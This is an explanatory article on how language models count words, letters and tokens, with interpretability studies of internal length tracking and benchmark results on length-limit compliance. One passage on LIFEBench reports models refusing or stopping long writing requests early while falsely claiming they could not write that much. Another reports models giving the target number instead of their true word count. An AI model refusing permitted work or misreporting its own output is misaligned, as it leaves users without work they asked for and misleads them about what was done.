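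When Ait Hou and colleagues had three models list the items before giving the total, accuracy on lists of 10 to 15 items rose to between 97% and 100%. General reasoning was less reliable. A version of Qwen trained to reason before answering still failed far more often on odd lengths than on even ones, though the researchers didn't test it with the instruction to list the items.

### Short sentences

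In an earlier test, models usually miscounted the words in ten-word sentences. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, gave 11 models 100 English sentences at each length from one to ten words. Each prompt contained a sentence and a question about its length, with no examples or request to write out the steps. Average accuracy was at least 95% for one or two words and below 20% for ten. In Chinese, where the models counted characters, it fell from 99% at one character to 60% at five and 10% at ten.

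These figures probably understate how well the models could count. The question was "How many tokens are in the sentence above?", but the researchers scored English answers against the number of words. A sentence of ten short words and a full stop is often 11 tokens, so a model could answer the question correctly and still get no credit. GPT-4o mini, one of the 11 models, could count 25 identical letters in Dai and Fan's test, which also suggests that the wording played a part.

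The average also hides differences between models. Xie and Lee note that o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, was good at counting words. Based on the overall result, they designed a prompt in which the model writes a countdown number before each word, so it never has to count several words silently.

### Letters and tokens

Character limits add a further difficulty because a token can contain several letters that the model doesn't see separately. The best-known example is that many models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry". Conde, Martínez and colleagues explain in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) that GPT-4o receives the word as three tokens, one of which is "berry". To count correctly, the model must have learned that "berry" contains two r's.

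Conde and colleagues asked GPT-4o to count the r's in 7,790 English words, and it got 15.25% of them wrong. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a small set of other words and their r counts, and the error rate fell to 0.74%. Errors in counting m's also fell, from 11.77% to 1.60%, but errors in counting a's hardly changed. The model had learned something about letters in general, though not enough to count all of them well.

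In *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to count the a's in random strings of a's and b's, changing the tokens but keeping the letters the same. The table gives the model's accuracy on strings of 20 to 30 letters, with 1,000 strings per format.

| How the letters appear | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| One unbroken string | 15.1% | 9.1% |
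| Spaces between letters | 16.1% | 24.9% |
| Commas and spaces between letters | 19.4% | 38.6% |
| Separators that make each letter a token of its own | 15.8% | 81.6% |

Separating the letters made little difference when the model had to answer at once. Writing out steps slightly lowered its accuracy on the unbroken string, since the letters it was stepping through weren't separate in its input. Accuracy improved greatly when the letters were separated and the model wrote out its steps.

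These results are now out of date for single words. Conde and colleagues already noted that newer reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, could solve the problem, and that an ordinary program counts letters far more efficiently. Longer strings were still hard for o1. Zhang, Cao and colleagues found that its accuracy was 50% on strings of 30 to 40 characters.

Researchers still use letter counting to study what models know about spelling, but they have to rule out guessing. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) balances its test words so that the answers one, two and three are equally common at every word length, and every word has the same number of repeated letters. Someone testing a character limit should take similar care, because if all the long texts in a test have 280 characters, a model can get them right by recognising a familiar limit.

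### A short counting test

The test should use the kind of text the application produces and the same counter that will check outputs against the limit. For a limit of 100 words, suitable lengths might be 47, 83, 96, 104 and 131, with about 20 texts at each. These include odd and even numbers and avoid round ones, which a model might guess. The prompt should define a word the same way the counter does.

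1. **Count supplied text.** Give the model each text in a new conversation and ask for the number of words as a single integer. Record how often the answer is exact and how large the misses are.
2. **Count the model's own text.** Have the model write replies without a length limit, then ask it to count each one in a new conversation. If the original request for 100 words is still in view, the model may simply repeat that number.
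3. **Repeat with written numbering.** Ask the model to write out every word with a number beside it and then give the total. Check that the numbered list contains the whole text.
4. **Repeat with code.** Let the model run the counter on the stored text. It shouldn't have to retype the text into the program, because it may introduce errors. When Dai and Fan had two models copy rows of identical letters into a tool call, the copies were exact only up to 420 and 448 items. Ordinary prose is probably easier to copy, but giving the program the original file avoids the problem.

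If the model fails the first step but passes the third, it can recognise the words but can't total them silently. If the limit is on list items, the model can number them in its answer, but numbering every word would spoil a 100-word paragraph. If the model fails the third step too, the numbered list often shows why. For example, the model may treat "same-day" as two words while the counter treats it as one. Errors only on the model's own text suggest that the cause is something in its style, such as headings or tables, that the supplied texts lacked. A model that passes all four steps and still writes 130 words for a 100-word limit has a problem with planning or priorities, or with counting while it writes, which none of these steps tests.

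## How a model keeps count internally

A wrong count can have two causes inside the model. The model may never have computed the count, or it may have computed it but its answer doesn't depend on it. A wrong answer alone doesn't show which happened.

Researchers tell the two cases apart with the kinds of tests Dai and Fan used. A probe, such as their linear formula, shows whether the internal state contains the count. In an intervention, researchers change that state and check whether the answer changes too.

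Many of these tests target one part of a layer. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). An attention head weights the tokens it can access and passes a weighted average of their information to the current token. The MLP then transforms each token's state separately.

### Line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku

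*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of a working count, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, such as email archives and court rulings. The researchers replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose so that no line exceeded a chosen width, between 15 and 150 characters. The prompt doesn't give the width, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines. By the third line, it predicted breaks in the right places with high probability.

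In the main example, the line width is 50 characters. The current line has 42, and the likely next word is "aluminum". With a space before it and a full stop after it, the word needs ten characters. Only eight remain, so the model should start a new line.

The model first adds up token lengths, which it learned in training. Attention heads in the first layer estimate the number of tokens since the last line break, multiply it by about four (the average number of characters per token), and adjust the result if recent tokens are longer or shorter than average. Heads in the second layer refine the estimate, which still has a typical error of about five characters.

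The model stores this count as a position on a curve that twists through about six dimensions of its internal state. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinct in a small space, whereas 150 counts on a straight line would have to be either very spread out or too close together to tell apart.

Next, the model compares the count with the line width. The state at each line break represents the length of the line that just ended on a curve similar to the one for the count. Some attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, rotate the curves so they line up when the current count is slightly below the width. These heads then put more weight on the previous line break, which signals that the end of the line is near. One boundary head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but others respond at different distances, so together the heads can distinguish the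 two.

Finally, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. It represents these quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. In tests on real text, such a boundary scored true line breaks above other positions 91% of the time.

### Changing and disrupting the count

To check that the model uses this count, Gurnee and colleagues removed the part of the internal state that holds it. This had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, they also replaced the state for a count of 42 with the average state for other counts. Editing just the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model started a new line. Editing the number of characters remaining also changed this.

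Some inputs disrupt the count. In records of changes to computer code, the characters "@@" mark a place where a line count may need to restart. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the line length. Attention heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attended to the "@@", and the model no longer predicted the break reliably. Most of the 180 two-character sequences they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that caused serious disruption mostly came from code or acted as separators, such as ">>" and "}}". Inserting "@@" also disrupted the model when the prompt explicitly asked which of two pieces of text was shorter.

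Gurnee and colleagues didn't study how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines into one estimate. The character count also restarts at every line break, so it never has to go far past 150, while a 100-word reply has over 500 characters by OpenAI's conversion rates.

### Stated and inferred lengths

Unlike a numeric limit, the line width is never stated. Dunefsky and colleagues link the two cases with the ten-word sentence task, in which they found three attention heads in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-70B that count down to the end of the sentence. The heads' combined output rises steadily as the sentence approaches its target length, whatever that length is.

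In a prompt such as "Write a 10-word sentence", the model stores the target length at the token "-word". Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the state at that token in a prompt for a longer sentence with the state from a prompt for a shorter one. The model then became more likely to produce the closing word at the shorter length. The replacement worked from about layer 4 to layer 18, so the countdown heads probably read the target in layer 18.

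The same heads also handle lengths that the model infers. When a prompt contains two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third will be about as long. Replacing the states at the ends of the first two strings with those for a shorter length made the model predict that the third would end sooner. The states for stated and inferred lengths are similar, and the heads compare position with target on the same kind of curve as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The line-breaking study is therefore relevant to explicit limits, at least for single sentences.

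There is weaker evidence that models use an internal estimate of length when writing longer replies without a stated limit. Merzouk and colleagues used their probe for the number of remaining tokens to find a direction in the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B. Shifting the state along this direction changed the average length of answers to school mathematics problems from 227 tokens to as few as 155 or as many as 283. However, they didn't compare this with shifting it in a random direction, and they say it is still unclear whether the model normally uses this estimate.

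### Other models and other quantities

Two groups have repeated parts of the line-breaking study on open models, and both report differences from Anthropic's results. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) includes Llama-3.1-8B, while T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) covers models from five families. T-Tech wrapped 1,000 documents to 150 characters per line and checked whether each model's top prediction was a line break wherever one belonged. It also fitted probes to estimate the number of characters since the last break. In the table, an R² of 1 means the probe's estimates were perfect, and 0 means they were no better than always guessing the average.

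| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² | Layer of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12% to 20%, depending on size | 0.36 | 6 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |

Model size doesn't explain these differences. The largest GPT-2 model got 20% of the breaks right, far fewer than the smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suspects that the training data matters more, particularly how much formatted text it contains.

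The open models also have a curve, but T-Tech's results differ from Anthropic's. A probe could read the count from Claude 3.5 Haiku with an R² of 0.985 after the second layer, whereas the best layer for probing the open models was always the third or later. Three dimensions captured at least 94% of the variation in every open model except GPT-2, while capturing a similar share in Claude 3.5 Haiku took six. T-Tech used only one line width, which may explain some of the difference. It also ran no interventions, so its results show that the count can be read from the open models but not that the models use it.

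Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer to predict line breaks at a fixed width. The curve that represents the count appeared during an abrupt change in training, just as the predictions became accurate. Removing the count had no effect early in training but harmed the predictions more and more as the curve took shape.

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) tested whether models represent other ordered quantities in the same way, looking at bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. The representation formed a clean curve when the model could work out the quantity from the token itself. When the model had to combine information from several positions or extract meaning, the representation took up more dimensions or had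 no coherent shape. This isn't a strict rule, since the character count in a line also combines several positions and is still represented neatly. But it isn't safe to assume that a model tracks words, list items or tool calls as neatly as it tracks characters on a line.

### A readable count and a wrong answer

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) describes what looks like a count that models represent internally but don't use in their answers. Venkatesh gave five small models a prompt containing "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and asked how many times the word appeared. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answered 10, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14.

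Even in the models that failed, probes at the end of the prompt could still recover the number of repetitions. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probes' R² was above 0.99 in every layer, including the one where the wrong answer became dominant. In Llama-3.2-3B, it fell only to 0.93 by the last layer.

To find where the answer went wrong, Venkatesh applied each model's final output step to the states of earlier layers. This method, called the logit lens, shows the answer the model would give if it stopped at a given layer. In Llama-3.2-1B, the MLP in layer 14 of 16 changed the answer from 12 to 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the answer changed from 14 to 10, and the MLP in layer 26 of 28 then changed it back to 14. In all three failing models, the wrong answer took hold between 85% and 93% of the way through the layers.

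The number the MLP overwrote was often wrong too, although Venkatesh describes it as the correct count. Before layer 14, Llama-3.2-1B favoured 12 for lists of 8, 9, 10, 12 and 15 words. Before layer 26, Llama-3.2-3B favoured 10 for lists of 10, 11 and 12. A probe can therefore read the right count from a state even when the model's own output step would give a different number.

The interventions had mixed results. Setting the output of the layer-14 MLP to zero never corrected Llama-3.2-1B's wrong answers. Its answer stayed at 8 for lists of 9 to 11 words and rose to 16 for lists of 12 and 15. For a list of eight words, which the model had counted correctly, the answer fell to 7. In Llama-3.2-3B, Venkatesh also tried replacing the output of the layer-26 MLP with its average over prompts that listed different words. The second column of this table gives the number the model favoured just after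 the intact MLP, and the others give its final answers.

| Words in the list | MLP intact | MLP output set to zero | MLP output replaced with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 14 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 14 | 14 | 13 |

With the average in place, the answers stayed within one of the true count. This is the study's best evidence that the model has a count it does not use, since the rest of the model could still produce roughly the right number.

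Llama-3.2-3B also answered correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words, and after two rewordings of the question. No separator helped Llama-3.2-1B, although it did answer 10 when the list repeated the digit 1 or 0 instead of a word. Commas corrected Qwen2.5-1.5B's count in one test, but no separator did in another.

Venkatesh fitted the probes for repeated words to 13 prompts in which each extra word also made the prompt one token longer, so the probes could have detected the length of the prompt rather than the number of apples. Consistent with this, Qwen2.5-3B still answered 10 when "banana" replaced one of the ten apples, as it would if it were using the length of the list. Varying the number of apples in prompts of constant length would show which of the two the probes detect.

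### Suppression in the last layers

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, found a similar pattern when models count letters in a word. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The correct answer was one, two or three equally often, so guessing would be right a third of the time, and most models did little better than that. The Qwen and Gemma base models usually answered "1" whatever the word.

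Probes on the last token of the word recovered the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers, but the last layers then moved probability away from the correct answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last MLP accounted for about 4% of the probability, the final attention heads for 9% and the final MLP for 8%. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the effect came from the final MLP, at about 7.5%. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions had much the same problem.

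Both studies therefore place much of the problem near the end of the model, but they differ on how well the model preserves the count until then. In the letter task, the probes for Qwen2.5-3B became less accurate between the end of the word and the end of the prompt, so some of the count was missing by the time the model had to answer. Venkatesh's probes were nearly perfect at the end of the prompt, though prompt length may have made them more accurate.

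The evidence for suppression is also weaker in the letter study. Datta and colleagues measured it only on examples that the model got wrong. In those examples, the wrong answer must become more probable than the right one at some point, so we would expect some late shift in probability. They also didn't test whether removing the suppressing parts would produce correct answers.

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) proposes a different explanation for why a model may hold a count but not use it. A model's output layer has a direction for each token, and a token scores highly when the internal state points in that direction. Garcia found that the direction encoding the count was nearly perpendicular to the directions for the digits, so the count would barely affect the digits' scores. This finding alone is weak evidence for the explanation, because any two random directions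 in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

Garcia retrained parts of Qwen3-8B on a counting task. Retraining only the output directions for nine digits raised accuracy from 14% to 61% when the model had to choose among those digits. Accuracy was 60% when the model could choose any next token, but zero when it generated its answer freely. A small retraining of the attention heads raised accuracy in free generation from 7% to about 96%, so the output layer can't be the whole problem. Retraining the attention heads may also have improved the count itself, because probes on the last layer became more accurate afterwards.

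A repair that works in one model may not work in another that makes the same kind of mistake. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of a late MLP in models that tended to give an even number for lists of odd length. This change corrected 20% to 25% of the errors in two Qwen models but only about 5% in Gemma 2 27B. In the larger Qwen model, it corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct answers wrong.

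Their probe also had a limited range. When they fitted it to lists of up to ten words and tested it on lists of 11 to 15, it estimated about ten every time. A probe's accuracy at short lengths is therefore poor evidence that the model holds a usable count at longer ones.

### Why attention gives proportions

In other cases the count does seem to be missing. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tried to read a total between 1 and 10 from a model's state at the point of answering. The reading was right 99% of the time when the model had written out its reasoning first, and 24% of the time when it hadn't. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

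The arithmetic of attention shows how a total can get lost. Suppose a row contains a copies of one symbol and b copies of another. An attention head gives each copy of the first symbol a score p and each copy of the second a score q. It then divides by the sum of all the scores, a step called softmax normalisation, so that the weights add up to 1. If u and v are the information that the two symbols carry, the head's output is:

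(a·p·u + b·q·v) / (a·p + b·q)

Doubling both a and b doubles the top and bottom of the fraction, so the output stays the same. The head can therefore pass on the proportion of each symbol but not the total. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves this for models that have no information about position and let every token attend to every other, which means such a model can't distinguish "10" from "1100".

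An earlier experiment supports this explanation. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) trained small models to count the cells of the same colour in a grid. A standard transformer was right 25% to 32% of the time. A version without softmax or the step that rescales internal states was always right.

Language models have information about position, and subtracting positions is one way they can work out a total. If a list starts at token 200 and the current token is number 260, subtraction gives the list's length so far in tokens. The model still has to convert that length into words or characters. Claude 3.5 Haiku does this by multiplying by an average token length and then adjusting the result.

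*Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) shows how a model can also count using a marker that occurs exactly once, such as a token at the beginning of the text. If a head gives equal scores to the marker and to each of n words, the marker's weight is 1/(n + 1), and the model can work out n from that weight. The heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku use the previous line break in a similar way, since their attention to it falls as the line gets longer.

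Precision becomes a problem as the count rises. Going from 9 words to 10 lowers the marker's weight from 0.100 to 0.091. Going from 99 to 100 lowers it from 0.0100 to 0.0099, a change about 90 times smaller. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) analyses a related method in which the MLP has to turn such a weight back into a whole number, and proves that the MLP's size must grow in proportion to the length of the text.

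Yehudai and colleagues also describe a method that keeps the counts of different tokens separate by giving each token in the vocabulary its own dimension. Qwen3-8B has only 4,096 dimensions for about 152,000 tokens, so tokens have to share dimensions and their counts interfere. In tests on Gemini and Gemma models, counting was accurate with only two distinct symbols and got worse as the number of distinct symbols grew. The interference matters most when a model has to count one particular word among many others, and less for a limit on total length, which doesn't require a separate count for each word.

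Transformers also rescale their internal states to a standard length, a step called layer normalisation. This seems likely to erase a total, but Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, show that the total can survive as an angle. Suppose the marker contributes a fixed arrow and each counted token adds a short arrow at right angles to it, with a length of ω times the marker's. After n tokens, the combined arrow has turned by:

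θ = arctan(ωn)

Rescaling changes the arrow's length but not its direction. If ω is 0.01, the angle is 5.7° after ten tokens and 6.3° after eleven, compared with 45.0° after 100 and 45.3° after 101. Each additional token still changes the angle by less than the one before, but these changes shrink much more slowly than the marker's weight does.

Shaffy and colleagues then calculate how large a model's parameters must be to recover every count up to a maximum length L, after rounding to the nearest whole number. For a model with softmax attention and no layer normalisation, the parameters must grow in proportion to L. If layer normalisation follows the attention step and has its own learned scale, they must grow as L to the power of ¾, so doubling L requires parameters about 1.7 times as large instead of twice as large. With layer normalisation but no learned scale, doubling L requires parameters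 about 2.8 times as large. A model can avoid this growth by having a separate output for each possible count, but the margin between the right answer and the others then shrinks as L increases.

Neither analysis sets a specific limit on how many words a model can count. Shaffy and colleagues study one attention head in one layer, but a language model has many heads and layers. A model also doesn't have to recover the total from an average if it writes a running count in its text.

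## Measuring whether output limits are kept

A counting test uses finished text, so a tester also has to measure the replies a model writes when given a limit. One reply isn't enough, because a model's replies to the same request usually differ in length.

### Setting up the test

Tests should use tasks that a model can do well at every length tested. A translation, for example, should be about as long as the original, so a 50-word translation of a 300-word letter fails the task even if it meets the limit. The main test in *LIFEBench* therefore uses tasks with flexible lengths: 120 open questions, 40 documents to summarise, 80 reasoning problems and 120 requests for creative writing.

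A developer should test with requests from the actual application, because the type of task affects the result. When asked for an exact length, 19 of the 26 models in LIFEBench scored lowest on summaries. When asked to continue a text, 21 scored markedly lower as the text got longer. A test with short questions would therefore probably overstate how well a model keeps to a limit in a tool that summarises reports.

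Each task should appear with every limit and every wording. With 30 tasks, three limits, three wordings and three replies to each prompt, the test needs 810 replies. Another 90 replies to prompts with no limit show how long the model's replies are by default. If those average 60 words, good compliance with a 100-word maximum is weak evidence that the model follows the instruction.

Every reply should come from a new conversation with the same settings and system prompt as the application. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, collected three replies per prompt. *LexInstructEval* (2025), a benchmark of detailed instructions about words and sentences, averages its scores over four runs. Replies to the same task tend to be similar, so three replies to each of 100 tasks are less informative than one reply to each of 300. Zhan and colleagues estimated the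 uncertainty in their results by resampling whole tasks, keeping all the replies to a task together.

The software's cap on output tokens should be far above the word limit in the prompt. Otherwise the counter may record a pass for a reply that the cap cut off at 95 words.

It's also worth reading some raw replies before calculating anything. Zhan and colleagues left two Gemini models out of their main results because the saved replies averaged about three words, whether the target was five words or twelve. They couldn't rule out that their own software had failed to save part of each reply.

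### What to report

Suppose the target is exactly 200 words and a model writes replies of 180, 200 and 230 words. One of the three complies, so the compliance rate is 33%. The length deviations are −20/200, 0/200 and 30/200, or −0.10, 0 and +0.15.

The signed deviations average +1.7%, so the replies ran slightly long overall. A signed average can hide large errors, since the deviations of a 100-word and a 300-word reply to a request for 200 words average to zero. The average absolute deviation, which ignores the direction of each miss, is 8.3%. But a few extreme replies can dominate it, since a 2,000-word reply to a request for 16 words has a deviation of 12,400%.

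LIFEBench therefore converts each deviation, D, into a length score between 0 and 100. The formula depends on the instruction.

| Instruction | Reply below the target (D < 0) | Reply on or above the target (D ≥ 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 100 × e^(5D) | 100 × e^(−2D) |
| At most | 100 | 100 × e^(−2D) |
| At least | 100 × e^(5D) | 100 |

The same three replies get these scores:

| Reply | Deviation | Exactly 200 | At most 200 | At least 200 |
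|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 words | −0.10 | 60.7 | 100 | 60.7 |
| 200 words | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 230 words | +0.15 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 100 |
| Average | +0.017 | 78.2 | 91.4 | 86.9 |

Two of the three replies satisfy "at most 200", and only one satisfies "exactly 200". The 180-word reply gets the lowest score for "exactly 200" even though it is closer to the target than the 230-word reply. *LIFEBench* penalises short replies more heavily because a user can delete surplus text but would have to write the missing text. A reply that is 10% short loses as much as one that is 25% over. This weighting makes sense for a draft, but not for a form that rejects anything over 200 words.

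A length score can be high even when every reply breaks the limit. If every reply to "at most 200 words" has 210 words, the average score is 90.5 and the compliance rate is zero. For a strict limit, the compliance rate should come first, followed by the deviations, which show how large the misses are and in which direction.

The report also needs some measure of answer quality, such as the share of required facts that each reply contains. Pyatkin and colleagues, who created IFBench, had GPT-4.1 rate how well each reply answered the prompt with the constraint removed. They found that training on constraints can lower quality.

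### LIFEBench's results from 2025

LIFEBench combines 360 tasks with ten lengths and the three instructions, for 10,800 prompts. The lengths double from 16 to 8,192. Half of the tasks are in English, with limits in words, and half are in Chinese, with limits in characters.

Its English counter keeps contractions whole but splits at hyphens and colons, so it would count 11 words in the returns-policy passage, compared with 10, 12 and 8 for the other three counters.

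In May 2025, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60 when asked for an exact length. The other three were o3-mini (75.4), Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on (61.3) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (60.0). A model would score 60 if all its replies were about 10% too short, or if they were all about 26% too long. When asked for "at most" a given length, 19 models scored above 90, compared with six when asked for "at least" a given length.

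The averages hide large differences between lengths. These are some of the exact-length scores:

| Model | 16 | 128 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7 | 81.8 | 77.8 | 66.9 | 16.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 58.0 | 77.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 72.8 | 37.0 | 54.3 | 39.4 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 4.1 | 1.6 |

GPT-4o's scores fell sharply for targets above 1,024 words because its replies stopped getting much longer. When the target was 8,192 words, it missed by 86% on average. At that target, over 10% of replies across the models stopped early on purpose or refused the request, for example with a false statement that the model couldn't write so much.

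Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a different problem at 16 words. With reasoning on, its average absolute deviation was 131%, but it still scored 58. A few very long replies among many close to the target can produce this combination, so it helps to look at individual lengths as well as averages.

### Passing a maximum by writing too little

A model can score well on a maximum just by being brief, since even an empty reply complies. In LIFEBench, GPT-4o's replies to prompts asking for "at most 16,384 words" averaged roughly 650 words, 96% below the maximum, and all of them complied. That length may well have suited the tasks, but the perfect score doesn't show that GPT-4o could control the length of a 16,000-word text. When the prompt asked for exactly 16,384 words, its score was only 0.9.

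Doubao-1.5-Pro had the highest average score for maximums, 99.9, but scored only 48.7 on exact lengths. Its results for exactly 32 words suggest that it tends to write too little, which helps it stay under a maximum but lowers its score on exact lengths. Its score for 32 words was 42.6, with an average absolute deviation of 24%. If every reply had been at least 32 words long, that deviation would have given a score of at least 62, so many replies must have been too short.

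Minimums, by contrast, are harder to meet when they are large. GPT-4o scored 99.7 or more on every minimum up to 512 words, but only 1.9 for "at least 8,192 words".

Testing the same limit with all three instructions helps the tester distinguish a model that controls its length from one that habitually writes short or long answers. For a maximum, the tester should also check whether the answer is complete. If a customer asks how to return a damaged item and needs an address, a deadline and a form, a 20-word reply that gives only the address meets a 100-word limit but doesn't fully answer the question.

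### Whether models know how much they have written

LIFEBench also asked models to end each reply with its actual word count and told them not to give the target instead. It did this for 60 of its tasks, with targets from 128 to 8,192 words, and compared the reported number with the program's count.

Most models wrote too much for the shorter targets and too little for the longer ones. The counts they gave for their own replies were off in the same direction, but closer to the target than the real counts. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, usually gave the requested number even when its reply had a different length. The target in the prompt evidently influenced these counts, so a tester can't use a model's own count to prove that it met the target.

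o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported their output lengths relatively accurately, although Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently underestimated its own. These models were also among the best at meeting exact lengths. This correlation may mean that awareness of length helps a model follow a limit, but more capable models may simply be better at both.

To see whether models lose track gradually, LIFEBench also asked them to insert a marker after every 100 words. o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on kept the markers close to 100 words apart, while Qwen2.5-7B left gaps of 50 to 800 words. Most models spaced the markers roughly 100 words apart in shorter replies, but the spacing became less regular as the requested length grew.

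In the cases that LIFEBench examined, Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted a reply in its reasoning, counted the words and revised the draft if the count was wrong. This helped somewhat with short targets but failed with long ones.

### From IFEval to IFBench

IFEval, published by Zhou and colleagues in November 2023, made it common to test instruction following with a program instead of a human or AI judge. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction, including limits on words, sentences and paragraphs. It reports both the share of individual instructions that a model follows and the share of prompts in which the model follows every instruction. Under strict scoring, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts and PaLM 2 S in 43.1%, about 7 and 13 points below their scores for individual instructions.

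By 2025, many leading models scored over 80% on IFEval, including some with only two billion parameters. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that the models had become good at IFEval's 25 instructions rather than at following precise instructions in general. Their replacement, IFBench, tests models on 58 new instructions in 300 prompts. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on it in 2025.

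This drop alone doesn't prove that the models had over-adapted to IFEval, because Pyatkin and colleagues chose difficult instructions on purpose, such as one that asks for two statements for every question. Their training experiments are better evidence. They trained small models with a verifiable reward, using IFEval's instruction types and 29 new ones, none of them from IFBench. They also varied the range of numbers in training to see whether the skill carried over. The table compares the models on length limits from IFEval and on IFBench's counting category.

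| Model, 2025 | IFEval length limits | IFBench counting |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B before this training | 68.6% | 45.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B after this training | 89.3% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after this training | 90.9% | 67.7% |

Tülu's score rose by about 21 points on the kinds of length limit it was trained on and by about 8 points on the unseen counting instructions. Counting also improved less than the other IFBench categories in the breakdown. The score for instructions about particular words, for example, rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. The training therefore helped the model follow new kinds of instruction, but it helped less with counting.

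IFBench's counting score covers more than word limits. The category includes a range for the total number of words, but also using an exact number of numerals, mentioning a minimum number of different people, and writing every third or fourth word in French. Someone who cares about a 100-word limit needs the result for the word-range instruction alone.

Results also depend on when the instruction arrives. In a second version of IFBench, the model first answers normally and then rewrites its answer to satisfy the constraint. After the training, the version of Qwen2.5-7B that already followed instructions scored 45.9% on the ordinary test and 71.7% on the rewriting test. The version trained directly from the base model scored 55.8% and 50.0%. Rewriting isn't always easier, so a test should place the limit where it will appear in the application.

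### Limits on part of a reply

Many limits apply to one part of a text, such as "the third sentence of the second paragraph must have at most 12 words". LexInstructEval breaks each such instruction into a path to the text, a comparison and a value. Here the path leads to the number of words in sentence 3 of paragraph 2, the comparison is "at most" and the value is 12. The checking program follows the path, counts the words and compares the result with 12. If a rule covers every paragraph, the text fails it when any paragraph does.

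*LexInstructEval* has 2,475 instructions in English and Chinese, some about counts and others about content, such as the word a sentence must start with. In 2025, o3 had the highest strict score, 70.2%, followed by o4-mini with 67.3%. Claude Opus 4 scored 37.0% and GPT-4o 27.8%. On the hardest instructions, o3 scored 49.8%.

For o3 and DeepSeek-R1, the two models examined most closely, lengthening the path usually lowered accuracy more than adding a simple instruction did. If that holds for other models, a limit on each sentence in a particular section is riskier than two separate limits on the whole reply.

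The program agreed with human experts on 97% of 500 sampled checks. That is accurate enough to compare models whose scores are 30 points apart, but a checker that may be wrong 3% of the time can't establish that a model complies 98% of the time. A plain word counter avoids most of this problem because it doesn't need to detect where sentences end.

### Scores for models from 2026

In June 2026, Zhan and colleagues tested exact limits of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words on 100 factual or explanatory requests, counting words by splitting each reply at its spaces. In a separate test of seven models, any reply of 8 to 12 words passed. The table gives compliance rates for the plain, positive wording of each limit.

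| Model | Exactly N words | 8 to 12 words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.3% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning off | 62.7% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.3% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.0% | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 53.7% | 97.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 34.3% | not tested |
| Mistral Small | 24.7% | 76.7% |

GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, did nearly as well on exact counts as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most failures were near misses. Across the 11 models in the main analysis, 49.5% of replies had exactly the right length and the average absolute error was 0.71 words, so replies that failed were off by about 1.4 words on average. Allowing a range therefore helps a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the exact count about four times in ten but never left the range of 8 to 12 words.

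For longer replies, *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapted LIFEBench to limits of 32 to 1,024 tokens. Its scores aren't comparable with the original LIFEBench scores because the unit and range of lengths differ.

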